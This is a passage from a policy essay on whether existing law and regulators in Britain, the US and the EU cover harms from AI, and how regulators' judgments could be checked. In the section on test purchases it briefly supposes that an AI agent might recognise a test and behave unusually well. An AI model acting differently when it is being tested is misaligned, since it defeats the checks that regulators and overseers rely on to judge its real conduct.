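William Malcolm of the ICO said the regulator had the powers it needed to the extent that a harm involves processing personal data. That is close to true by definition, and it leaves open how many AI harms involve personal data. Under more specific questioning, he acknowledged that a model cannot delete data, so the ICO has to work out which filters or blocks would do instead. He also accepted that questions about foundation models remained open.

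Some uses of AI have no sector regulator. Mary-Ann Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, said social security is less strongly regulated than healthcare. She said the tax authority had used AI to look for parents who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, and that in 63% of the cases the parents had not left permanently. Asking the FCA or the medical regulator whether its own rules were adequate would not reveal that problem.

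Regulators may also hear mostly from firms they already regulate. The Bank of England cited consultation responses as confirmation of its judgment, and the food workshop included no consumer group. Some evidence suggests that who comments affects the rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on American federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that businesses influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. But respondents don't always defend the status quo. Most of those who wrote to Britain's commission on AI in healthcare called the current rules insufficient. Those least likely to respond are probably outside the regulatory system, such as an unlicensed chatbot company and the customers who followed its advice.

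A regulator that admits a gap may have to explain why it didn't speak up sooner, and may lose work to a new body. The evidence for this motive is indirect, because officials rarely say they are avoiding blame. But the hearing did show how regulators respond to a possible rival. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked whether AI should have its own regulator, as medicines do. Breeze said Ofcom had a good grasp of its sectors and would want any coordinating body to delegate to it. Stephenson said the government should first fund the existing regulators properly. These answers are sensible, but we would also expect them from organisations that want to keep their remits.

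Growth duties could have a similar effect. The FCA and the PRA have had a secondary objective to support competitiveness and growth since 2023, and the committee asked how the ICO and Ofcom would balance growth with protecting the public. Malcolm thought the two need not conflict, and pointed to the ICO's sandbox and its advice service for start-ups. Nobody at the hearing said a growth duty had stopped them from proposing a rule, and the duty may only mean that officials know which answer ministers would prefer.

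Finally, a regulator can't count breaches if it has nobody to look for them, so a shortage of staff can make the law seem to work better than it does. Capacity varied across the three bodies. Ofcom has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and Breeze said it had the resources to keep up. But it oversees an estimated 150,000 online services, about 2,500 per specialist. The EHRC, with its frozen budget, is much worse off. Stephenson said the government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity before its spending review, but never did so with the EHRC. Local Government Lawyer quotes an EHRC statement that it would need extra money to take on the government's AI principles and had no plans for dedicated guidance.

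The shortage affects real cases. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software didn't recognise him. He had a claim under equality law but couldn't have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. Still, the EHRC was the most open of the three about what it couldn't do, so a lack of money doesn't necessarily make a regulator overconfident.

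### Why a regulator may exaggerate the gaps

Regulators can also use a gap in the law to argue for more powers, staff and money. The EHRC's complaint served its own interests, even if it was accurate. The FDA did get new powers after saying that it might need them, but it uses them to let companies file fewer submissions, so it probably wasn't trying to expand its own role.

Malcolm said at the hearing that the ICO had enough powers, when he could have asked for more. This counts in favour of his judgment, though less than it would if Parliament had not just given the ICO new powers. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, the ICO will be able to compel witnesses and require technical reports on AI systems, which the company under investigation will pay for.

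A regulator's view of its own law can also depend on who is in charge, as it did when the CFPB and the FTC changed their positions under a new administration.

These motives conflict, so we can't tell from a regulator's self-interest alone whether its judgment is wrong. Outsiders also disagree. In 2020, before ChatGPT, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, concluded that Britain did not need a new AI regulator but that all regulators had to adapt (ITPro, *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*). By 2026 the Treasury Committee was accusing financial regulators of taking a wait-and-see approach, and the Joint Committee went much further.

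### The Joint Committee's proposal

The Joint Committee published its report, also called *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September, after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten oral evidence sessions. The committee accepted that many laws may already apply to AI, but called the overall picture "patchy and confused".

Its main objection was that British law puts most responsibility on deployers, while the companies that design AI systems have too much freedom to pass liability on to them. In an accompanying summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee added that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. The February hearing had confirmed part of this, although companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data.

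The committee's proposed AI bill would:

- set heavier duties for riskier systems and lighter ones for uses such as shopping or planning a social event
- ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques
- require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- make every company in the supply chain take steps to prevent unacceptable risks, according to its role
- oblige organisations to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people
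- create a single independent body to monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish breaches.

The fourth proposal has the strongest argument, because providers often know more about a model's faults than deployers do, and the proposal would give providers a reason to use that knowledge.

The arguments for and against a single AI regulator are more evenly balanced. People would know where to complain, and one body would be responsible for the gaps between sectors. But that body would have its own reasons to find gaps that only it could fill, and it would still need the FCA to explain lending and the medical regulator to explain diagnosis.

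It also matters which older technology AI most resembles. Baroness Chakrabarti compared it with medicines, which can do great good and great damage and can't be sold without approval. Breeze asked whether it was closer to electricity, which governments mostly regulate through its uses. Trials can test a medicine because it has a stated purpose and a dose. A general-purpose model has neither, and the FDA is struggling with this problem even for medical chatbots. Prior approval therefore looks more workable for a particular high-risk use, such as software that profiles prisoners, than for the underlying model. The comparison with electricity also has a weakness, because it has no equivalent of AI's ability to find flaws in a bank's software.

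The proposed bans go further than the summary suggests. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they would cover the development of very powerful systems, such as "Artificial General Intelligence", that risk widespread and very serious harm. Experts disagree about what "Artificial General Intelligence" means. Someone would have to decide whether a model qualified before its developer had finished training it, and perhaps before anyone knew what it could do.

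Most of the committee's evidence was testimony from people who had chosen to give it, so it can't be used to estimate how common these harms are. But some witnesses presented measurements. Stephenson, for example, cited a Home Office report that found the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database falsely matched Black women at rates of up to 9.9%. That is a strong reason to doubt that existing duties had prevented discrimination, whether or not a new regulator is needed.

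The government's position changed little in response. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, had told the committee on 25 February that existing liabilities apply in the same way whether or not a tool uses AI, according to a second transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The government's reply to the report was due on 14 November. When it didn't appear, campaigners complained to the prime minister in the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published by the Open Rights Group. In its reply of 20 November, the government again relied on existing specialist regulators.

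Two days before that reply, another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. They include the lack of any legal power to examine a model before release, require reports of serious incidents or stop a deployment. The committee also points out that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, depends on companies' cooperation. Most of the gaps concern developers of the most capable models, so they could exist even if every sector regulator were right about its own sector. The MPs did not think one law would be enough and suggested combining five approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

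### The case for keeping the law general

The best-known argument against writing law for a single technology is 30 years old. At a conference on the law of cyberspace, the American judge Frank Easterbrook told the specialists that they didn't have a real subject. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, recalled a law school dean who was proud that his school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts hear cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses and the treatment of sick horses. Someone who collected all these cases would learn a lot about horses, but might miss the principles of contract and negligence that courts use to decide them.

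Easterbrook's second argument was that lawyers' predictions about new technology are often wrong, so a law built on them is likely to be wrong too. He noted that the law had not yet settled how to deal with the photocopier, and computers were changing much faster.

This argument holds up well in many AI cases. Regulators fined TSB over its failed computer migration without needing a law specific to computer migrations. The FTC could act against a "robot lawyer" because the law on false advertising applies whatever the advertiser sells. A general rule also treats humans and machines alike, so a company can't avoid it by switching from one to the other.

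But Easterbrook wanted legislators to improve the law as it stood in 1996, by making the general rules clearer and creating property rights where none existed. His argument therefore supports regulators who ask for a better general rule, but not those who deny that the present rule has a gap.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies similar reasoning to today's calls for new technology laws. It argues that early legislation has hidden drawbacks, because established companies can shape it and governments may enforce it selectively, and concludes that "the law must not chase" technology. America's main computer crime statute, passed in 1986, suggests that a mistake in such a law can last much longer than the technology. Prosecutors used its wording against people who were allowed to use a computer but did so for an improper reason, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021.

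Definitions of AI also age quickly. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that national governments and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations. If they had agreed sooner, the EU might have passed an AI law with no chapter on the models behind ChatGPT. A definition can also be too broad. The industry complained, for example, that the SEC's proposal could cover a spreadsheet.

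The Joint Committee would put broad principles in the statute and leave the details to codes that a regulator can update. That should help the law last, but it gives up some of the certainty people want from an AI law. Banks already have broad principles in the Consumer Duty, and they waited 30 months for practical examples of how those principles apply to AI.

AI laws can also burden companies by overlapping with existing rules, as they did for European makers of medical devices. Even the legislators came to see this as a problem. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 amendments eased the overlap for medical devices and also cover products such as toys and lifts. But existing laws overlap too. A British lender that uses AI to refuse loans may have to answer to the FCA about its treatment of customers, the ICO about automated decisions and the EHRC about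 discrimination. A new AI regulator could simplify this if it replaced some of that supervision, but would make it worse if it became a fourth body asking for documents.

### Lessig's answer

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had been at the same conference, replied to Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* in 1999. He argued that legal rules control behaviour alongside social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the way the physical world or a piece of software is built. Many legal rules work only because the architecture supports them.

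One of his examples was pornography. A law against selling it to children works fairly well in a shop, because the clerk can see that a customer is a child. In the 1990s, website operators could not see their visitors, so the same rule protected children much less online, and reinterpreting it would not change that. But legislators could change the architecture by requiring websites to find out visitors' ages.

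Britain eventually did this in July 2025, when Ofcom began requiring pornography sites to check ages under the Online Safety Act. Breeze told the Joint Committee that many people had doubted the sites would comply, but that services have introduced the checks. Some children can still get round them with software that hides their location. He compared the checks to a fence that a determined person can climb, and said they are still useful because most children who report seeing harmful content were not looking for it.

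Lessig's point explains several of the difficulties with AI better than Easterbrook's. In each case the rule's wording still applies, but a fact that made the rule effective has changed. Payment law works well when a person notices who is getting the money, and when an AI agent pays, no person is there to notice. The ban on price-fixing relies on competitors having to communicate, which leaves evidence, but two landlords with the same software may never need to. A food factory's detailed safety plan was a sign of care when writing one took effort, and AI now makes it easy. Easterbrook's approach is a better guide where AI is just a new way to do a familiar wrong, such as lying to customers.

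### How law falls out of step

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has identified four different problems that new technology can create for the law, and only some of them call for a new law. When people say that the law lags behind technology, they often speak as if speed were the only problem.

| Problem | An example from AI |
|---|---|
| New conduct may need a rule of its own | A developer can release a model that is very good at hacking, and no British regulator can insist on testing it first. |
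| It is unclear how an existing rule applies | European authorities disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. |
| An existing rule covers too much or too little | American device law required a new submission for every significant software update. British rules on payment fraud refer to deceiving "a consumer", which may leave out a consumer's AI agent. |
| A rule has lost its purpose | A driving test for humans does little to make a self-driving car safe. |

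Regulators who say existing law covers AI are mostly dealing with the second problem, for which guidance is a reasonable response. The other three usually need somebody with the power to change a rule. But Bennett Moses has argued that "technology" makes a poor target for regulation, because what matters is what people do with it and whom it harms. On that view, a law against pricing tools that coordinate rents makes more sense than a law about AI in general.

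Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, distinguishes three ways of thinking about law and technology. In what he calls Law 1.0, lawyers ask how established principles apply to new facts. In Law 2.0, policymakers ask whether the rules achieve their purpose, and write new ones if they don't. In Law 3.0, they ask whether the technology itself could prevent the harm.

The 2023 joint American statement that AI was not exempt from existing law was a Law 1.0 answer. It was a good one, but many people who asked about AI wanted to know whether the rules would protect them, which is a Law 2.0 question. A payment agent that can't send money to a new account without its owner's approval would be an example of Law 3.0. It would prevent some losses that a refund rule or a fine couldn't, but it would also block some payments the owner wants to make. Brownsword worries about relying too heavily on such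 controls, because people can disobey a rule they think is wrong but can't easily challenge software.

Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* also raises uncertainty about which institution should decide. A regulator can explain how its rule applies to a chatbot, but it is badly placed to settle alone who should have the last word on whether that is good enough, the regulator itself, a court or Parliament.

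### What the AI Act's delay shows

The EU is the best place to test whether a special AI law would do better. Its AI Act puts demanding duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. Providers have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

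The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, for example, but leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows their published standards can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had completed one, on how providers should manage quality, and were still working on the others.

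Banks have the same difficulty working out how much testing the Consumer Duty requires. An AI-specific law can clearly require somebody to do the work, but it doesn't make the technical problem easier.

Existing law has also been slow to adapt, so the Act's delay looks less unusual when set beside other measures.

| Measure | From | To | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA's practical examples on AI | *AI Update*, 2024 | Publication, 2026 | 2½ years |
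| British oversight of critical suppliers | Parliament's approval, 2023 | First companies designated, 2026 | 3 years |
| AI Act's first bans | Proposal, 2021 | In force, 2025 | 4 years |
| AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Proposal, 2021 | In force, 2025 | 4 years |
| American change plans for AI medical devices | FDA paper, 2019 | Final guidance, 2024 | 5½ years |
| AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, 2021 | Due in December 2027 | 6½ years |
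| AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products | Proposal, 2021 | Due in August 2028 | 7 years |

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the AI Act is a much bigger project than a set of examples for banks. It is also unfair to existing regulators, whose general duties already applied to AI while they worked on the details. A European who is turned down for a job because of a biased recruitment tool in 2027 will have to rely on equality and data protection law, as a British applicant would.

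The high-risk duties have never applied, so it would be wrong to say they have failed. Slowness is also not the only possible explanation for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the EU has only postponed the same excessive duties until December 2027. Philip Haynes, writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, links the changes to a growing political debate about how to balance innovation and competitiveness with protecting the public. Legislators may therefore have been willing to delay for reasons that had little to do with unfinished standards.

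The next two years should help show which of these explanations is right. If the standards arrive and the duties take effect on the new dates, the EU will have been slow but will have a working law to evaluate. A second postponement, or standards so vague that companies can satisfy them with paperwork alone, would suggest the design is at fault.

The same amendments also show that an AI law can respond fairly quickly to a clear harm. After people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate nude images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal. Britain brought its criminal offence into force in February, but Parliament had legislated for it before the scandal began. The British offence targets the person who creates the image, whereas the EU's ban also covers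 the company that supplies the tool.

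## How could these judgments be checked?

Many regulators who say existing law is enough have no AI cases to cite. A simple calculation shows that this lack of cases may prove little.

### What silence proves

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that its law has a gap. If there is a gap, ten people have been harmed because of it, and the regulator had a 5% chance of hearing about each case. It has heard of none.

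1. If there is a gap, each harm has a 95% chance of going unreported. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
2. If there is no gap, the regulator is certain to hear nothing.
3. Imagine 200 regulators in this position. Of the 100 with a gap, about 60 hear nothing. The 100 without a gap hear nothing either. So about 60 of the 160 silent cases hide a gap.

The lack of reports lowers the probability of a gap only from 50% to about 37%. If each harm had a 50% chance of reaching the regulator, all ten harms would go unreported about once in 1,000 times, and the lack of reports would lower the probability of a gap to about 0.1%.

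| Chance that each harm reaches the regulator | Probability of a gap after hearing nothing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 37% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

The starting even odds and the number of victims are both arbitrary. If a gap would have harmed 100 people, silence would be good evidence against it even if each harm had only a 5% chance of being noticed, because silence would lower the probability of a gap from 50% to less than 1%. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against gaps that cause common harms than against gaps that cause rare ones.

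The riskiest assumption is that the ten people notice or fail to notice the harm independently. Rejected borrowers may all stay silent because none of them can see how the model scored them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everybody would report the harm and a 50% chance that nobody could. Each person's chance of reporting is still 50%, but if nobody reports harm, the probability of a gap is now 33%, compared with 0.1% if they notice independently.

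Evidence from medicine suggests that 5% is not absurdly low. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often people report drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Those reporting systems relied heavily on doctors, who are better placed to recognise a side effect than a borrower is to recognise a biased model.

### Following one harm through the law

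A regulator can check its judgment without waiting for complaints. It can take one specific harm and write down which duty forbids it, who owes that duty, what power the regulator could use and what the victim would get back. Any missing or doubtful answer shows where to look for a gap in the law.

| Harm | Duty | Who owes it | Regulator's power | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A British bank's chatbot steers a customer to an expensive loan | Avoid foreseeable harm | The bank | The FCA can investigate and fine | Complaint to the ombudsman |
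| A wellbeing chatbot misses signs that its user is getting worse | Uncertain | Perhaps the supplier | The MHRA has none if the product isn't a medical device | A negligence claim, with no settled standard of care |
| A developer releases a model that is very good at hacking | No specific British duty to test it first | Nobody | None before release | A negligence claim that would be hard to prove |

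The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, did something like this with the law firm AWO in 2025. They examined how British law would apply to four imaginary AI assistants: one for mental wellbeing, one that manages purchases and investments, one that gives legal advice, and a companion that gradually pushes its user towards intolerant political views. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) reports that it was difficult to find an effective route to redress in any of the four cases. The institute's report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, calls what legal coverage exists "an awkward fit with real-world protection".

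The exercise showed where the law falls short. Data protection law, for example, gives users general information about how a company processes their data. According to Smakman, it doesn't entitle them to find out how the assistant behaved in their own case, which they would need for a claim. Asking only whether data protection law applies to assistants would have missed this gap, because the law does apply.

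The institute chose four scenarios where users were vulnerable or the effects could be widespread. Such cases can show that gaps exist, but not how often they affect people. Smakman concludes that the government's belief that existing regulation covers AI is unfounded, at least for these assistants. That conclusion is slightly stronger than four scenarios can support, since an ombudsman might be more generous to a victim than a cautious law firm expects.

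Researchers have also compared laws across countries. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (2025) finds that many national laws were written before advanced AI was widely used and focus on cybersecurity and data protection. Such a law may cover an attack on a phone network but barely address an AI system that cuts off a town's service by mistake.

Any such map describes the law on paper. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records which public bodies exist and what their mandates are, but not whether they have the staff, money or skill to use them. It found differences between legal form and practical force in Japan, Chile and the United Arab Emirates, and concludes that fieldwork would be needed to learn how widespread the problem is. A map can therefore test applicability fairly well and reveal some failures of sufficiency, but it is a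 weak test of enforceability.

### The American order to list powers

The US government once told its agencies to produce part of such a map themselves. On 17 November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-21-06. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gave agencies with regulatory powers until 17 May 2021 to publish a plan. A template asked each of them for five lists:

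- statutes that direct or authorise it to regulate AI specifically
- information about AI that it already collects from companies
- AI uses within its authority that deserve priority
- rules and processes that inhibit the development or sale of AI
- regulations it was planning or considering.

This was a good idea, but the form was badly designed. The first list is for statutes about AI, while most American regulators rely on general laws that never mention it. The FTC could have left that list blank and still had the power to sue a company for lying about its chatbot. The fourth list covers ways the law gets in the way of AI, but no list covers ways the law fails to protect people from it, so an agency could have completed the template without finding any gaps in protection.

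Vought recognised that gaps were possible. The memorandum states that the broader legal environment "already applies to AI applications", but that responsibility for decisions made by AI could be unclear in some cases. An appendix says that an agency considering regulation will often begin by assessing whether existing rules are adequate, but agencies were not asked to report the results in the template.

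Researchers at Stanford University looked for the agencies' plans in late 2022, about 18 months after the deadline, and found that around 88% of the agencies probably subject to the requirement had not met it. Some of those that did respond gave very little information. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) is a single sentence stating that the department "has no information" in response to the memorandum.

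In June 2024, the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that nobody had comprehensively surveyed the federal government's existing powers over AI. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, tried to map those powers from outside government. By then the joint American statement that existing law applies to AI was more than a year old. The statement may well have been right, but the government had not finished the inventory that would have helped outsiders check it.

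Agencies complied much better with a later order. In 2024, they had to publish plans for managing their own use of AI, and Stanford HAI found that 19 of the 24 largest did so by the deadline and the rest within several weeks. Describing how an office uses software is easier than analysing decades of statutes, so the comparison overstates how much better the later order worked. Still, it suggests that agencies will respond when they know a requirement applies to them, which many did not know in 2021.

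### Outside audits

That explanation comes from the GAO, the audit body that later found the gap in credit union supervision. In this kind of audit, the auditors compare each agency's documents with the written requirements, interview officials and publish recommendations. They then report for years on whether anyone has carried them out.

In December 2023 the GAO reported that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them the memorandum covered. Some agencies told the auditors that they had not known. According to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*, the office accepted that it had to help decide which agencies were covered but argued that nothing required it to tell them. The GAO also recommended that departments including Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior review their powers over AI and submit the missing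 plans.

An auditor has no stake in the answer and can compare agencies that would never compare themselves, but it can't make anyone act. The December 2023 audit made 35 recommendations on AI, most of them about agencies' own use of it. The GAO found that agencies had implemented four by July 2025. The Department of Transportation implemented one of the four when it submitted its plans, more than two years late. Officials from the budget office and the science office declined to meet the auditors for the 2025 review, although the science office sent written comments.

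The 2023 audit also checked only whether agencies had written the plans. To judge whether the plans were right, an auditor would need lawyers and a way to deal with disagreements among them.

### Asking lawyers who haven't spoken to each other

A regulator's own lawyers usually produce one agreed reading of the law, so outsiders can't see how contested it was. The regulator could instead give short factual scenarios to several independent lawyers and ask each of them separately whether the law applies, who is liable and what the victim could recover. It would then publish the scenarios, the answers and a measure of how much the lawyers agreed.

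Something close to this exists for the EU's AI Act. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to write extracts from the technical documents of 120 fictional high-risk systems. Three of a team of six legal experts then scored each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply with a particular article of the Act) to 5 (very likely).

The experts' agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one consistently harsh and the other lenient, and without them agreement rose to 0.786. The sharpest split was over whether a credit-scoring system met the duty to manage risks. One expert gave it a 1 and the other two gave it a 5.

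Lawyers also disagree about law that has nothing to do with AI. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two researchers trained in French civil law judged whether courts had applied particular articles without citing them. They agreed in 66.6% of 1,015 cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The study treats such disagreement as a sign that some cases are truly uncertain. A regulator could interpret its own results the same way. If nine in ten lawyers think an agent's supplier owes the saver a duty, it is reasonably clear that the law applies. If they split evenly, companies can't be expected to know the answer either, and the regulator should seek a court ruling or a clearer rule.

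Panels of lawyers are expensive, and software could be a cheaper alternative. The best model that Marino and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the middle expert's score on 113 of the 120 extracts. Newer models would probably do better. The weakest model they tested scored more generously than the experts on 54% of the extracts and more harshly on only 2%. A generous model is dangerous for this purpose because it would tend to confirm that there are no problems.

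Simpler tools have their own problems. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) ran six scenarios, including software that reads workers' emotions, a recruitment tool and a spam filter, through each of eight online questionnaires. The 48 resulting reports often gave a level of risk without establishing whether the user was a provider or a deployer, who have different duties under the Act. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create a false sense of compliance.

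Lawyers who agree may still share a mistake that a court later corrects. A scenario test also removes some of the difficulty, because the lawyers would be told what the system is. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of people trying to classify AI systems under the Act, found that it can be hard to say what "the system" is while a company is still developing it or plans to use it for several purposes.

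### Stress tests and test purchases

Legal analysis can't show what a product does to people, so some checks have to involve the product.

In a stress test, a supervisor asks every firm how it would respond to the same hypothetical shock, then combines the answers. The Bank of England has tested the major banks against severe recessions in this way since 2014. An AI version might assume that a widely used model gives wrong answers for two days, and ask each bank what it would switch off and what it would use instead. The combined answers matter more than any single one, because five banks with sensible plans may all depend on the same backup supplier.

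The Bank's simulations of AI trading agents, its response to the MPs who wanted AI stress tests, apply a similar idea to markets. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that they would focus on "herding" that could deepen a market fall. Any stress test covers only the shocks its designers imagine, so a bank can pass a test about herding and still fail because of a fault nobody anticipated.

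Regulators can use test purchases to look for ordinary failures. They write a customer's story, send someone to buy the product, and have experts grade what happened. The FCA's predecessor published the results of 231 such visits to six banks and building societies in 2013. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of the visits, and in another 15% they did not gather enough information to know whether their advice was suitable. Those advisers were licensed and supervised, so the results are much better evidence of whether the rules are sufficient than the wording of the rules could be.

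Test purchasing works well for chatbots because a script can hold thousands of conversations overnight, enough to catch rare faults that a small test would probably miss. British consumer authorities already have a statutory power to make test purchases, so they could start without new legislation.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots. A savings agent behaves differently when it has access to a customer's real accounts and history, so the tester would need convincing dummy accounts and help from a bank. The supplier, or the agent itself, might also recognise a test and behave unusually well. Even if the test produced a bad answer, someone would still have to decide whether the law required a better one.

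### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal harms that no one thought to test for. A reporting scheme needs a definition of an incident, a list of who must report, a deadline and an office that reads the reports. For AI, each report should also name the underlying model and its version.

Without that last detail, regulators might not notice that failures in different sectors have the same cause. Suppose a faulty update to one model causes a bad loan, a leaked medical letter and a misleading advertisement in the same week. The victims might complain to the FCA, the ICO and the CMA respectively, and each regulator would record one odd case. A shared record would show that all three failures involved the same model.

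*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found this problem across its sample. It describes incident-reporting arrangements in which "no actor holds the composite picture". Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions had a body to evaluate AI, but almost none had a law that attached any consequence to the body's findings. The study could not establish whether the offices named in the rules receive reports or act on them.

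Even long-established reporting schemes miss most incidents, a more basic limit that the drug studies illustrate. A company may also report less if it fears punishment. But a scheme doesn't need to catch everything, because raising the chance that an incident is reported from 5% to 20% would make an absence of reports much stronger evidence that incidents are rare.

### Saying in advance what would reopen the question

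Since a judgment can go out of date, a regulator could state when it makes one what would trigger a review. It would choose an event that outsiders can observe, name the person who watches for it, and commit to a review by a fixed date after the event.

Regulators and their advisers already do a weak version of this. The FSA's Science Council limited its finding to known AI tools and told the agency to stay alert, but did not name any event after which the finding would no longer hold. M-21-06 told agencies to re-evaluate their conclusions about risk "at appropriate intervals". The Bank of England told MPs that AI risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as financial firms planned to use more advanced systems. These warnings are sensible, but an official could do nothing this year and still comply with them.

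Fixed review dates are more common in British law. When ministers regulate businesses through secondary legislation, they normally have to provide for a review within five years. ChatGPT had not been released to the public five years ago, so AI also needs reviews triggered by events. Mills's levels of autonomy would work as triggers. For example, the FCA could promise to review its payment and advice rules within six months of a million British customers letting AI agents move money without approving each transfer.

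Triggers can fail if companies keep their products just below a threshold, or if a regulator picks a threshold it never expects to be reached. A regulator may also ignore its own promise, although Parliament would find that easier to criticise than a failure to stay alert.

### Scoring judgments as forecasts

The judgment that existing law is enough is partly a prediction, and meteorologists score predictions with a method Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecaster gives each prediction a probability, *p*. The outcome, *o*, is 1 if the prediction proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *o*)² over all the predictions, and lower is better.

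Suppose a regulator makes three coverage judgments, and two prove right.

| Confidence in each judgment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 3 | 0.277 |
| 60% | (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36) ÷ 3 | 0.227 |

The confident regulator scores worse because a single mistake at 90% is penalized so heavily. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time would do better, scoring 0.25. If all three judgments had proved right, the confident regulator would have had a much better score, 0.01 against 0.16.

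A regulator also gets its best expected score by stating its true confidence. One that believes a judgment is 70% likely to be right can expect a score of 0.21 if it says so, and a worse score of 0.25 if it claims 90%. Three judgments are far too few to rank anyone, though, and a regulator could improve its score by predicting only what is obvious.

Regulators have a good reason not to publish how likely their reading of the law is to be right. If the FCA said it was 70% sure that the law covers a chatbot, the first company it took to court would cite the other 30% in its defence. An audit body or a panel of independent lawyers could publish the probabilities instead. Regulators could also forecast only practical results, such as how often customers get their money back, and let the courts decide what the law means.

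A bigger obstacle is that most coverage judgments can't be scored at all. Ashurst's *DRCF* reports that the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom all hold that existing British legal frameworks apply to AI agents. SCL's *When AI Acts*, from a society for technology lawyers, sums up the CMA's guidance on agents as "Consumer Law Applies, Full Stop". These statements may well be true, but the regulators attach no date to them and don't specify what would count against them. Even if an agent ruined thousands of people, the regulators could still say the law had applied throughout.

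The four regulators' view could be rewritten as forecasts about the personal agents now on sale in Britain. The probabilities and thresholds below are invented.

| Claim | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | By the end of 2028, courts and the ombudsman will have decided at least ten cases about agents, and none will have excused a supplier because the agent acted alone. | 90% |
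| Sufficiency (prevention) | In 2,000 test tasks during 2027, agents will spend money against their instructions fewer than 20 times. | 70% |
| Sufficiency (remedy) | When the testers complain about those losses, suppliers will refund at least 80% of them within eight weeks. | 80% |
| Enforceability | When regulators request the records of 100 disputed transactions, suppliers will produce complete logs for at least 90 within 28 days. | 60% |

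The first forecast requires ten decisions because otherwise a lack of cases would make it come true. It would need to be worded so that having fewer than ten makes it void, not a success. If the prevention forecast failed and the other three came true, the score would be (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.16) ÷ 4, or 0.175. That is better than guessing, and the failed forecast would also show that prevention is where the law needs attention.

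People would argue about the thresholds, because twenty unauthorised payments in 2,000 tasks may be far too many for an agent that millions of people use. The test would also miss the case of the man whose agent locked up his savings, because that agent arguably did what he asked. To catch it, the testers would have to grade the agent's choices as well as whether it followed instructions, and the regulators would first have to say how good those choices need to be.
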